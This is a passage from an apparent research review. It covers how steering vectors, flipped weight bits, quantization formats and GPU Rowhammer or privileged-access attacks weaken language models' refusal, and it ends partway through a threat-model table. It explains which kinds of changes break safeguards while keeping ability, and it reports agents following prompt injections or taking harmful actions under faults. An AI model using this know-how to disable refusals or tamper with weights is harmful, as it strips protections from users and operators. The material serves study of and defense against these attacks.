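Length can also matter because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each part of a layer reads it. The long vector is almost perpendicular to the original activation, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$. Scaling it back to 100 shrinks everything that was there before by a fifth, and the refusal component drops from 8.8 to about 7.1. Had the random vector pointed slightly toward refusal, the component would have ended at about 8.9, which is still below 10. A long enough vector therefore dilutes the refusal signal whether it points slightly toward refusal or slightly away. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the dilution affects every other signal too, so it needn't change the balance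 between refusing and complying. Still, a tiny cosine can't rule out an effect on the refusal signal.

Two findings conflict with the idea that steering breaks refusal simply by pushing activations along the refusal direction. First, most of the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested broke refusal on more than one request. If the idea were right, at least half should have broken nothing, because about half of all random vectors point toward refusal. Second, a vector and its reverse can both weaken refusal, whereas reversing a harmful vector should strengthen it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models both ways. The two Qwen models mostly behaved as predicted, but in Llama-3.1-8B both directions did damage. Under one automated jailbreak, strong steering raised the jailbreak's success rate by 29.9 points in one direction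 and by 23.6 in the other.

The two sides of the dispute also studied different things. Trait vectors can overlap considerably with the refusal direction, and their effects were sometimes more than ten times the average effect of a random vector. Li and colleagues averaged over many requests, which hides any differences between individual requests. Korznikov and colleagues started from models that answered no harmful requests, so a vector that strengthened refusal would have appeared to have no effect.

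These results most plausibly mean that a vector can break refusal by opposing the refusal direction, which is often the most powerful way, but that a large enough disturbance can also break it in other ways. Developers have good reason to worry about a vector that points against the refusal direction, but they can't assume that one with a cosine near zero to that direction is safe. Monitoring or protecting only the refusal direction would therefore miss some of the ways refusal can break.

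### Correcting a steering vector

Li and Kasneci mainly wanted to repair steering vectors, and in August 2026 they proposed learning which component to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. They remove the component along a unit vector $u$ from the steering vector, just as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations, and scale the result back to the original length. An optimizer adjusts $u$ to make the steered model as likely as possible to use refusal words on harmful requests, under two constraints. The corrected vector must still produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts that call for the intended trait, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The optimizer raises the weight on each constraint while the model violates it and lowers the weight once the constraint is met.

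The researchers corrected vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They tested the corrected vectors on JailbreakBench requests, both unmodified and under six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in the optimization. The table gives mean attack success rates, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and jailbreak in brackets.

| | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
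|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned component removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the refusal direction undid only about 13% of the damage in Qwen-7B and 15% in Llama-8B. It undid 45% in Qwen-14B, but the attack success rate was still twice that of the unsteered model. Removing the learned component lowered the rate in Qwen-14B from 26.8% to 7.5%, below the unsteered model's 9.0%. This also worked against the three unseen jailbreaks.

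The modified vectors changed the intended trait about as much as the originals did, averaging 105% of the original change in Qwen-7B, 113% in Llama-8B and 88% in Qwen-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless instructions barely changed, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector. The constraints were essential for keeping these false refusals low. For one trait in Llama-8B, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised them by 15 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 52.

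Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. The success rates support a slightly weaker claim. Subtracting a freely chosen component and restoring the length can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees from its original one. The experiment therefore shows that a safer vector with much the same effect exists fairly near the original, which is good news for developers. It does not show that the original contained one identifiable harmful component. The rates below the unsteered baseline also support the weaker claim. The corrected vector has no component along $u$, so what remains must be strengthening refusal.

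The learned components give better evidence for a common ingredient. Cosines between the components for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so they overlap but aren't the same. The researchers averaged the components for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that hadn't been used to learn them. In Qwen-7B, this reduced the rise in attack success caused by sycophancy steering from 10.6 points to 4.7. A shared correction thus recovers about half of the loss, and the rest seems to be specific to each vector.

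Removing more components at once had no clear benefit. For power-seeking in Qwen-7B, removing two lowered the success rate by a further 2 points but cut the intended effect by more than half. Removing four or eight was no safer than removing one.

A correction like this still depends on the harmful requests used to learn and test it, and different random steering vectors broke refusal on different requests. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests on the steered model whenever the vector or its strength changes.

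### Vectors from narrowly trained models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In June 2026, Cao, Lou and colleagues asked in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* whether a steering vector could transfer this effect to a model that had never seen the bad examples. They computed vectors from the average difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model, then used them to steer the original.

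The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that received an answer judged both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
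| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In every model, steering did more damage than the fine-tuning that the vector came from. The fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the originals, but vectors derived from them still broke refusal. Steered answers also had less stray programming content than the fine-tuned models' answers, so they were more usable. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice had similar effects in Qwen3.5-27B.

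Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning partly because the main experiments added several times the average shift that fine-tuning had produced. When Cao and colleagues added the shift at its original size to Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was only 0.32%. It peaked at 37.4% with stronger steering and fell to zero at the highest strength they tried, where only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent.

Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase, so strength alone doesn't explain the effect. The content of the training data evidently matters too, and the researchers caution that arbitrary directions won't necessarily have the same effect. They suggest that differences in how vectors are built may explain some of the disagreement between earlier steering studies.

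"Misalignment" may be too broad a word for what these tests measured. The original tests for emergent misalignment used open-ended questions about subjects such as power and social views, and a misaligned model could still refuse direct requests for harm. Cao and colleagues instead used two sets of direct harmful requests. Refusal failed across 16 categories of harm after training on one narrow task, but these results don't show whether a steered model would volunteer harmful ideas in an ordinary conversation.

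## What a few flipped bits do to a model

A bit flip changes a single stored number, whereas a steering vector shifts thousands of activations at once. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits, and flipping a random one usually makes no visible difference. Occasionally it leaves the model unable to write a sensible sentence. A flip can also weaken a safeguard while leaving the model about as capable as before, and the flipped weight counts as a fragile site only in this last case.

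### Sign, exponent and fraction

The common 16-bit format float16 works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction. For ordinary values, a sign bit $s$, a stored exponent $e$ and a stored fraction $f$ stand for

$(-1)^s \times \left(1 + \tfrac{f}{1024}\right) \times 2^{\,e-15}$

A weight of 0.15625, for example, is $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Different single flips would change it as follows.

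| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| None | $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$ = 0.156 |
| A fraction bit | $1.375 \times 2^{-3}$ = 0.172 |
| The sign bit | $-1.25 \times 2^{-3}$ = −0.156 |
| One exponent bit | $1.25 \times 2^{-2}$ = 0.313 |
| Another exponent bit | $1.25 \times 2^{13}$ = 10,240 |

Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, as *RangeGuard* (2026) works out, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two. Another widespread format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits and so allows far larger jumps. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) give the example of one flip turning a weight of 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

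The model multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the products. If a weight changes by $\delta$ and the activation is $x$, the sum changes by $\delta x$. With $x = 0.5$, the fraction flip in the table changes the sum by 0.008, which will rarely matter. The larger exponent flip changes it by about 5,120, which would outweigh all the other terms. The same weight acts on every token, so the error appears at every position in the text. Sun and colleagues traced one such error and found it had spread to the whole output of the next layer. An error in a single activation starts at one position, and the model's rescaling often absorbs it.

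An exponent flip that shrinks a weight almost to zero is close to removing it, but one that makes a weight enormous is more like Kazemi and colleagues' override of a neuron. Ablation studies may therefore be a poor guide to what bit flips can do.

### Random errors

Hardware produces some bit flips by accident, so engineers have studied random errors for longer than deliberate ones. Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million random faults into models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, one fault per run. On average, scores fell by 2.28%. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with two flipped bits in one weight. They flipped two bits because error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit. Scores fell by 3.2% on written tasks, where a long calculation can go wrong at any step, and by 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks, where a small disturbance seldom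 changes which of four options scores highest.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three models across 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by no more than about 5 points on any task, but the effect varied greatly between bits. In one test on activations, the most damaging exponent flip lowered a Phi model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while most other flips had little effect.

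The damage from random bit flips evidently depends far more on which bits flip than on how many. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits, or roughly 200,000 per run, in OPT-125M, a very small model with 8-bit weights. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 runs, but in 26 its ability to predict text collapsed. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these runs one at a time, they found single flips that could cause a collapse.

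It's less clear whether mixture-of-experts models are safer. A fault in an idle expert should have no effect, and Huang and colleagues (not the group that removed attention heads) found that memory faults lowered a Phi mixture model's accuracy on science questions by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for its ordinary counterpart. Sun and colleagues found that faults hurt a Llama-based mixture model more than an ordinary model on multiple-choice questions, but less on written tasks. They suggest that an error spreads from the faulty expert to later routers, which then choose different experts. When they put faults only in the routers, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, but translation quality fell by only about 2%. The two groups used different models and numbers of flips, so their disagreement may not reflect anything general about mixture models.

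### Collapse and fluent mistakes

When a random flip does cause visible damage, the output may be incoherent, or fluent but wrong. On the mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues found repeated or meaningless tokens in 13.28% of outputs after memory faults and in about 1% after computation faults. Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced such text. Many other wrong answers were fluent, including one in which a plus sign became a minus halfway through the working and the model carried the mistake to the end.

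*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping one exponent bit, chosen to do damage, reduced accuracy to zero in each of three reasoning models. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, flipping a random exponent bit within a limited part of the network left accuracy at 6%. In one example, this model produced gibberish even though the flipped bit was in an expert that processed only 4% of the tokens. This may be because attention lets later tokens draw on the corrupted ones.

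A model in this state neither refuses requests nor helps with them, much like a model that has lost a super weight. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would still count the attack as successful.

### Safeguards under random errors

Most of this research measures accuracy, not safety. An exception is *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents, or models that act through software tools. The researchers flipped two bits in one random weight in each of more than 4,300 runs. Some runs tested whether the agent resisted prompt injection, an attack that puts hostile instructions in text the agent reads. The researchers compared only runs in which the agent still completed its task, so that broken models wouldn't count as safe or unsafe. Other runs placed the agent in a scenario where it could choose a harmful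 action.

| Model | Injection succeeds: intact | With random fault | Harmful action: intact | With random fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Random faults hardly changed the injection rates. Harmful actions rose noticeably for Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly for the other two models, and Rubey and colleagues acknowledge that they need better statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

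The researchers then took one random fault that had let an injection succeed and kept it in Qwen3.6-27B for the whole injection test. The injection success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on the tasks set in a workplace chat program. The model completed 58% of ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before. A random fault can therefore weaken a safeguard and leave ability intact. We can't infer how common such faults are, because the researchers picked this one for having already caused a failure. Resistance to injection is also a different safeguard from refusal.

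Flips in activations can have a similar effect when a server stores the activations for reuse. To save time, the server keeps some activations from a shared opening text, such as a company's standing instructions, and uses them for many requests. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) examined single flips in these stored activations that left the model fluent. Among the answers that changed, 2% went from right to wrong in programming, 6% in multiple-choice reasoning and 59% in factual questions. In a test where a policy required the model to refuse, after 11 of 30 flips in fraction bits, the model refused but then added a medical claim. An automated check for refusal phrases would have missed all 11.

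### Chosen flips

In *PRISONBREAK* (2024, revised 2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues weakened refusal in ten open models by flipping at most 25 chosen bits in each. The models kept most of their ability. Their average scores on six short benchmarks fell by 0.8 to 5.6 points. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where one model lost 12 points.

These weights count as fragile sites if a small change means flipping only a few bits. The change in a weight's value can still be large, since one flip can multiply it by tens of thousands. The contrast with random errors is striking, since some 200,000 random flips usually did little to OPT-125M. But that was a far smaller model with a different number format, and the researchers measured its ability to predict text. A closer comparison would make the same number of random exponent flips in the same ten models and measure both refusal and ability.

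### Refusal fails while its direction stays active

To look for the internal cause, Coalson and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the intact Vicuna-13B using the method of Arditi and colleagues. They then measured its cosine similarity, at every layer, with the activations at the last token of harmful requests. A prompt-based jailbreak lowered the similarity, and removing the refusal direction reduced it to zero by construction. After the bit flips, the model refused far less often, but the similarity stayed close to that of the intact model, so harmful requests were still producing the best-known internal marker of refusal.

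A model can lose refusal in this way if something else outweighs the marker. Suppose the signals for refusing total 5 units and those for answering total 3, so the model refuses. If the flips add 4 units to the signals for answering, the model answers, even though the refusal signal still measures 5. Coalson and colleagues suggest something similar, that the flips strengthen activations associated with responding. The flips could instead have damaged whatever turns the marker into words of refusal, and the cosine can't distinguish between these two explanations. The second would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm.

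The evidence is limited for a claim about ten models. The researchers measured the cosine in only one, a Vicuna model, and Vicuna models have weaker safety training than most of the others. For a second model, Qwen2-7B, they plotted the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in two dimensions. In the last layer, harmful requests still formed a separate cluster after the flips, whereas removing the refusal direction moved most of them close to the harmless ones. This supports the idea that the two changes work differently.

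In the map of a middle layer, however, the harmful requests in the flipped model clustered tightly with those in the model without a refusal direction, and away from those in the intact model. The two changes may therefore have similar effects in the middle layers and different effects later. Such maps distort distances, so neither the similarity nor the later difference is strong evidence, but the middle layers are a reason to doubt that the mechanisms are wholly distinct. A cosine measurement in Qwen2-7B would have helped to settle this.

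The flips could also have suppressed one of the other refusal directions found by Wollschläger et al. and Joad et al., while leaving the averaged direction almost unchanged.

A more direct test would be to add the refusal direction to the damaged model and check whether refusal returns. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) did this for another kind of failure. Ouro models pass each text through the same layers several times, and with fewer passes they refuse less, although their activations still encode that a request is harmful. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, adding the direction during one pass raised refusal of harmful requests from 32% to 91%. This suggests that the signal had been too weak and the rest of the mechanism still worked. In the flipped Vicuna model the signal already looked normal, so the fault is probably elsewhere.

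The same experiments show that models can differ greatly in how much their refusal depends on a single direction. Removing the direction with the full number of passes cut refusal from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. In a model like the second, a normal reading along the direction would be weak evidence that refusal still works. Coalson and colleagues' result suggests that refusal can fail despite a normal reading even in a model that depends heavily on the direction.

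### Lower-precision numbers

Many operators *quantize* models, storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit integer format represents each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 times a shared step size. With a step of 0.00125, the weight of 0.15625 used earlier becomes 125 steps. Flipping one bit of that integer changes the weight by at most 128 steps, or 0.16. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that errors add a bounded amount in integer formats but multiply the value in floating-point ones.

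Studies of random errors have found integer weights relatively resistant to bit flips. Sun and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy after two-bit faults in a weight. Huang and colleagues ranked integers as the most resistant format, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. However, single bit flips caused OPT-125M to collapse even though its weights were 8-bit integers.

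*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, July 2025) compares the effects of deliberately chosen bit flips on two Llama models and Phi-4-mini, across four number formats. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and INT8 and INT4 are integer formats. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the three models.

| Format | No flips | 25 flips | 150 flips |
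|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 8% | 86% | 88% |
| FP8 | 8% | 11% | 42% |
| INT8 | 9% | 37% | 80% |
| INT4 | 10% | 69% | 84% |

Eight-bit formats made refusal harder to break, but INT8 had lost most of this advantage by 150 flips. FP8 was the most resistant, largely because the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B never rose much above its starting point. On the other two models, it reached 57% and 67%. Coalson and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller Vicuna model, where the success rate was 36.5% for 8-bit integers and about 90% for each of three floating-point formats.

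A format's resistance to random errors poorly predicts its resistance to chosen ones. Four-bit integers withstood random faults almost perfectly in Sun and colleagues' tests, but they were the weakest of the quantized formats against chosen flips here. Bfloat16 was the most vulnerable format to random errors, but in the Vicuna model it was about as vulnerable to chosen flips as the other floating-point formats. Flips that do nothing dominate the averages over random faults, while someone choosing which bits to flip needs only a few that work.

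The largest change a single flip can make to a weight doesn't explain the difference between the integer formats either, because it is half the format's range in both. Zahran and colleagues expected quantization to make damaging flips harder to find, and a low success rate could reflect that difficulty rather than a lack of such flips.

Disagreement among the judges is another reason for doubt. For the FP8 version of Llama-3-8B, one judge flagged 59.7% of answers as harmful before any bit had changed, while the other two flagged less than 4%. The table uses one of those two. Zahran and colleagues' comparison also covers only attack success, not exam scores, so it doesn't show how much ability the models kept after 150 flips.

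## What has been shown on real GPU memory

Most studies of bit flips simulate the fault by changing a stored number in software. Causing it through hardware is harder, because someone has to flip a bit in a memory chip without having permission to write to it. The relevant memory is in graphics processing units (GPUs), which run nearly all large language models. NVIDIA makes most of them, and researchers have concentrated on its cards.

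### How Rowhammer disturbs memory

DRAM, the common type of memory chip, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit close together in rows, and their charge leaks away, so the chip restores every row many times a second. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows beside it. If a program activates one row often enough before the next restoration, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it since 2012. The program never accesses the damaged data, so the rules that keep one program out of another's memory don't prevent it.

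Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the later DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers responded by adding a defense inside the chip that is designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Researchers have since bypassed it on DDR4 and some DDR5 memory.

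Rowhammer allows much less choice of which bits to flip than a simulation. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their locations differ from card to card. To flip a damaging bit in a model, a researcher therefore needs it to be stored in a weak cell.

### What error correction can repair

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can notice and repair some errors. The version on the NVIDIA cards in this research repairs one wrong bit in a protected chunk of memory and detects two. A toy code with the same properties stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory should hold 0000, then:

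| Bits flipped | Memory holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | repaired to 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | error detected, no repair possible |
| 3 | 0111 | "repaired" to 1111, the wrong value |

The last repair is wrong because 0111 is one flip away from 1111 and three away from 0000, and the code always picks the valid pattern that takes fewer flips to reach. Real ECC needs far fewer extra bits. A textbook code of this kind protects 128 bits of data with nine more, but it has the same limits. Any two of its valid patterns differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave one valid pattern a single flip away from another.

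ECC takes up memory and can slow a card down. Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that ECC is off by default on cards with GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs. Some cloud providers also let customers turn it off.

### The first flips on a graphics card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto published the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU in July 2025. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out, with error correction (ECC) turned off. They found eight bits that flipped across four banks (sections of the memory chips).

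The experiment produced eight bit flips in GPU memory. A single flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight lowered accuracy by 56% to 80% in the five image classifiers tested, including AlexNet and ResNet50. Language models can collapse in the same way. Image classifiers don't refuse requests, so the experiment didn't test safeguards.

Coalson and colleagues have also used Rowhammer to weaken language models' refusals on a real GPU with GDDR6 memory, in the laboratory and with ECC off.

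The attack in *GPUHammer* works only if the attacker can run a program on the same card as the victim and both parties' data are in the same memory bank. This could happen when a cloud provider shares one card among several customers. The researchers told NVIDIA in January 2025, then Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and said in a July notice that ECC had stopped the bit flips in the researchers' tests. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the company advised owners to turn on ECC for several generations of workstation and data-center cards, which was good advice against the attack as it then stood.

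### From a flipped bit to the whole machine

The earlier work produced eight bit flips on one card, so it was unclear how common the weakness was. Hu and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations, Ampere and Ada, and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable with ECC off, the default setting. They got an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in the earlier work.

Their attack targeted a GPU's memory tables rather than a model. These tables record which parts of memory each program may use, and a flipped bit in one of them can give a program access to memory that isn't its own. In this way, a program with no special privileges gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and all of the main computer's memory. GeForge, another attack from spring 2026, also turned GPU memory faults into wider access to the system.

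In a third attack, *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) from the Toronto group also corrupted a GPU's memory tables, then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to gain root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer. According to the summary published by Semiconductor Engineering (2026), this worked without disabling the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of the main memory a device can reach, whereas the other attacks that spring needed it off.

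These are failures of system security, and the main results do not concern refusal or accuracy. They are still relevant to both, because an attacker who can write to all of a card's memory can change the weights of any model loaded there, and no longer depends on which cells happen to be weak. ECC does not help at that stage, because it guards against bits that change by accident. When a program writes a new value in the normal way, the hardware computes new check bits to match.

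ECC still blocked the first step. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains that neither the 2025 attack nor GPUBreach worked with ECC on. Kaspersky, a security software maker, also says ECC stopped all the attacks before August 2026.

### How ECC failed

In August 2026, the Toronto group published GPUThor, the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on NVIDIA cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives the main figures. The researchers tested four Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), spending 24 hours on each of four banks. With ECC off, they got between 72,000 and 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte, depending on the card, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack.

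A simple calculation indicates why so large an increase matters. A gigabyte contains about 67 million chunks of 16 bytes. If $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ chunks, the expected number of chunks with two flips is about

$\dfrac{n^2}{2N}$

so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many pairs. The last column below applies this formula to the reported rates.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Expected pairs per gigabyte |
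|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GDDRHammer, spring 2026 | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor on the A5000, August 2026 | 377,552 | about 1,060 |

(Hu and colleagues put their own rate at around 2,000 flips per gigabyte, which would still give only 0.03 pairs.) At the two lower rates, nearly every error is a lone flip that ECC can repair. At the highest, pairs are common, and the corresponding formula for triples, $n^3/(6N^2)$, gives about two per gigabyte. The researchers counted 306 pairs and two triples in the A5000's four banks. The agreement is only rough, since flips aren't really random and the count covers four banks rather than a gigabyte, but it suggests that ECC failed simply because there were so many flips.

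Those counts come from cards with ECC off. The researchers also turned ECC on in their own A6000 and attacked one bank for a day. They recorded 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one every two hours, and one that it silently changed to a wrong value while trying to correct it. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. The Next Web reports that within a day the card flagged itself as defective and in need of replacement.

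The researchers also gained root access to the host computer while ECC was on. The Next Web reports that this worked on all four cards, while The Hacker News describes it for the A6000, which is the safer reading. The Next Web also presents the counts of pairs and triples as results with ECC on, which conflicts with the more detailed figures in The Hacker News.

For a language model's safeguards, the silent error is the most worrying of these results in principle, because a wrong weight that leaves no trace in the error log could persist until someone reloads the model. In practice it is the least useful to an attacker, since the test produced one such error in a day, at a location nobody chose, along with 11 crashes. Coalson and colleagues needed to flip as many as 25 particular bits to weaken refusal, and most random flips have no noticeable effect. GPUThor therefore gives little reason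 to think that anyone could disable refusal flip by flip on a card with ECC on. Root access is the more serious threat, since whoever controls the host can replace the weights.

### NVIDIA's current advice

The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and also to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to CyberInsider. The researchers kept it private until NVIDIA updated its guidance in a notice on August 21. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, summarized the notice for its members a few days later.

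NVIDIA still recommends ECC on every card that supports it, but no longer considers it sufficient protection. A driver update alone won't solve the problem either. NVIDIA tells owners to combine ECC with an IOMMU that is switched on and actively isolating the GPU, which it expects to block or greatly limit the route from the GPU to the host. It also advises them to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share cards between users, and choose data-center products where security matters most.

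The advice about the IOMMU is probably sound but not sufficient, because GPUBreach exploited driver bugs to reach the host even with an IOMMU in place. NVIDIA can patch such bugs one at a time, but the weakness in the memory remains. The researchers think a complete fix needs new hardware, either ECC that can repair several bits at once or stronger defenses built into the memory. In the meantime, they advise against sharing a physical card between customers who don't trust each other.

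OSG's network has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which also use GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that either is vulnerable, but a card's absence from the list of four doesn't establish that it is safe.

### Data-center cards

The largest models mostly run on server cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips. The public evidence on HBM is much more reassuring, but there is less of it. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA reported no bit flips on cards with HBM2e under GPUThor's access patterns, and the researchers found none on HBM either.

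HBM is not immune to bit flips, however. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite experiments on specialized test equipment in which bits in an older version, HBM2, began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row. That is more than DDR4 needs but far fewer than DDR3 needs. When researchers fail to cause flips on a finished card, the memory may be resistant, or nobody may have found access patterns that work on it yet. The A6000's history is a reason to be cautious about assuming resistance. In 2025 researchers caused so few flips on it that GDDR6 looked highly resistant, but a year later the rate was thousands of times higher.

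The Next Web, citing the technology site BleepingComputer, reports that the GPUThor paper says the attack on the host can still work on A100s, which have the same class of error correction. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of flips on HBM, unless it means that the A100's error correction would fail in the same way if someone caused enough flips. NVIDIA hadn't confirmed or denied the claim when The Next Web's article appeared.

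### Dangerous answers without Rowhammer

On October 29, 2026, CNN reported on research by Eclypsium under the headline *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The research used a different kind of attack from GPUThor. Eclypsium sells protection for hardware and for firmware, the low-level software built into devices. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration.

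Eclypsium's researchers changed a model's weights while it was running on an NVIDIA platform. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and, in a separate result, told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says the change takes under a minute and that users would notice nothing. Two independent hardware security specialists endorsed the findings.

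Unlike Rowhammer, the attack requires privileged access. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes a "sufficiently privileged component" that changes the model in memory after the usual checks on its file have finished. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) names the host machine's operating system and graphics drivers among the easiest targets. An attacker therefore starts with roughly the level of control that GDDRHammer and GPUBreach had to gain by flipping bits, and can change the weights through ordinary writes, which ECC isn't designed to stop.

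The questions were harmless, so the dangerous answers were also not failures of refusal. The demonstration does show that changed weights can shift particular answers on real hardware without the user seeing anything wrong. Someone with the same access could probably alter refusal too, since many changes to weights have weakened it in other experiments, but the reported results don't include a test of that.

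An NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. That doesn't contradict Eclypsium's argument, which concerns what happens after those protections fail. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, but NVIDIA's part in the work and the outside endorsements make the basic result unlikely to be wrong.

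### Attacks outside research

No attack on GPU memory outside research appears to have been reported publicly. TechSpot noted in 2025 that nobody was known to be exploiting the first attack, and later coverage of GPUThor and Eclypsium describes demonstrations but names no victims. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on November 15, 2026, so the difficulty of reproducing the work may not deter attackers for long.

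The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no attacks have occurred on cards with ECC on than on cards with it off. With ECC on, an attack like GPUThor would cause logged errors and sudden resets that an operator could hardly miss. With ECC off, a flipped bit produces no error message, and an operator might mistake a partial loss of refusal for an ordinary bad answer.

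## Who could make such changes, and whether they would need to

How much a small change to a model matters depends on who can make it and what else that person could do instead. A "small change" here means altering a few weights or bits, or adding a vector to the activations. The threat model for the first GPU attack was an ordinary customer who happened to share a card with the victim, while Eclypsium's researchers began with privileged access to the machine. The table compares six situations.

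| Situation | Access and knowledge | Easier alternatives | What a small change adds | Outside safeguards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who holds open weights | All the weights and the software that runs them | A jailbreak, a ready-made version without refusal, retraining | Little beyond some saved computing | None, unless the person runs one |
| Insider or intruder with write access | The developer's stored weights or live servers | Misusing an unfiltered account, poisoning training data | Speed, and perhaps a change that is harder to notice | Filters, logs, approval by a second person, file checks |
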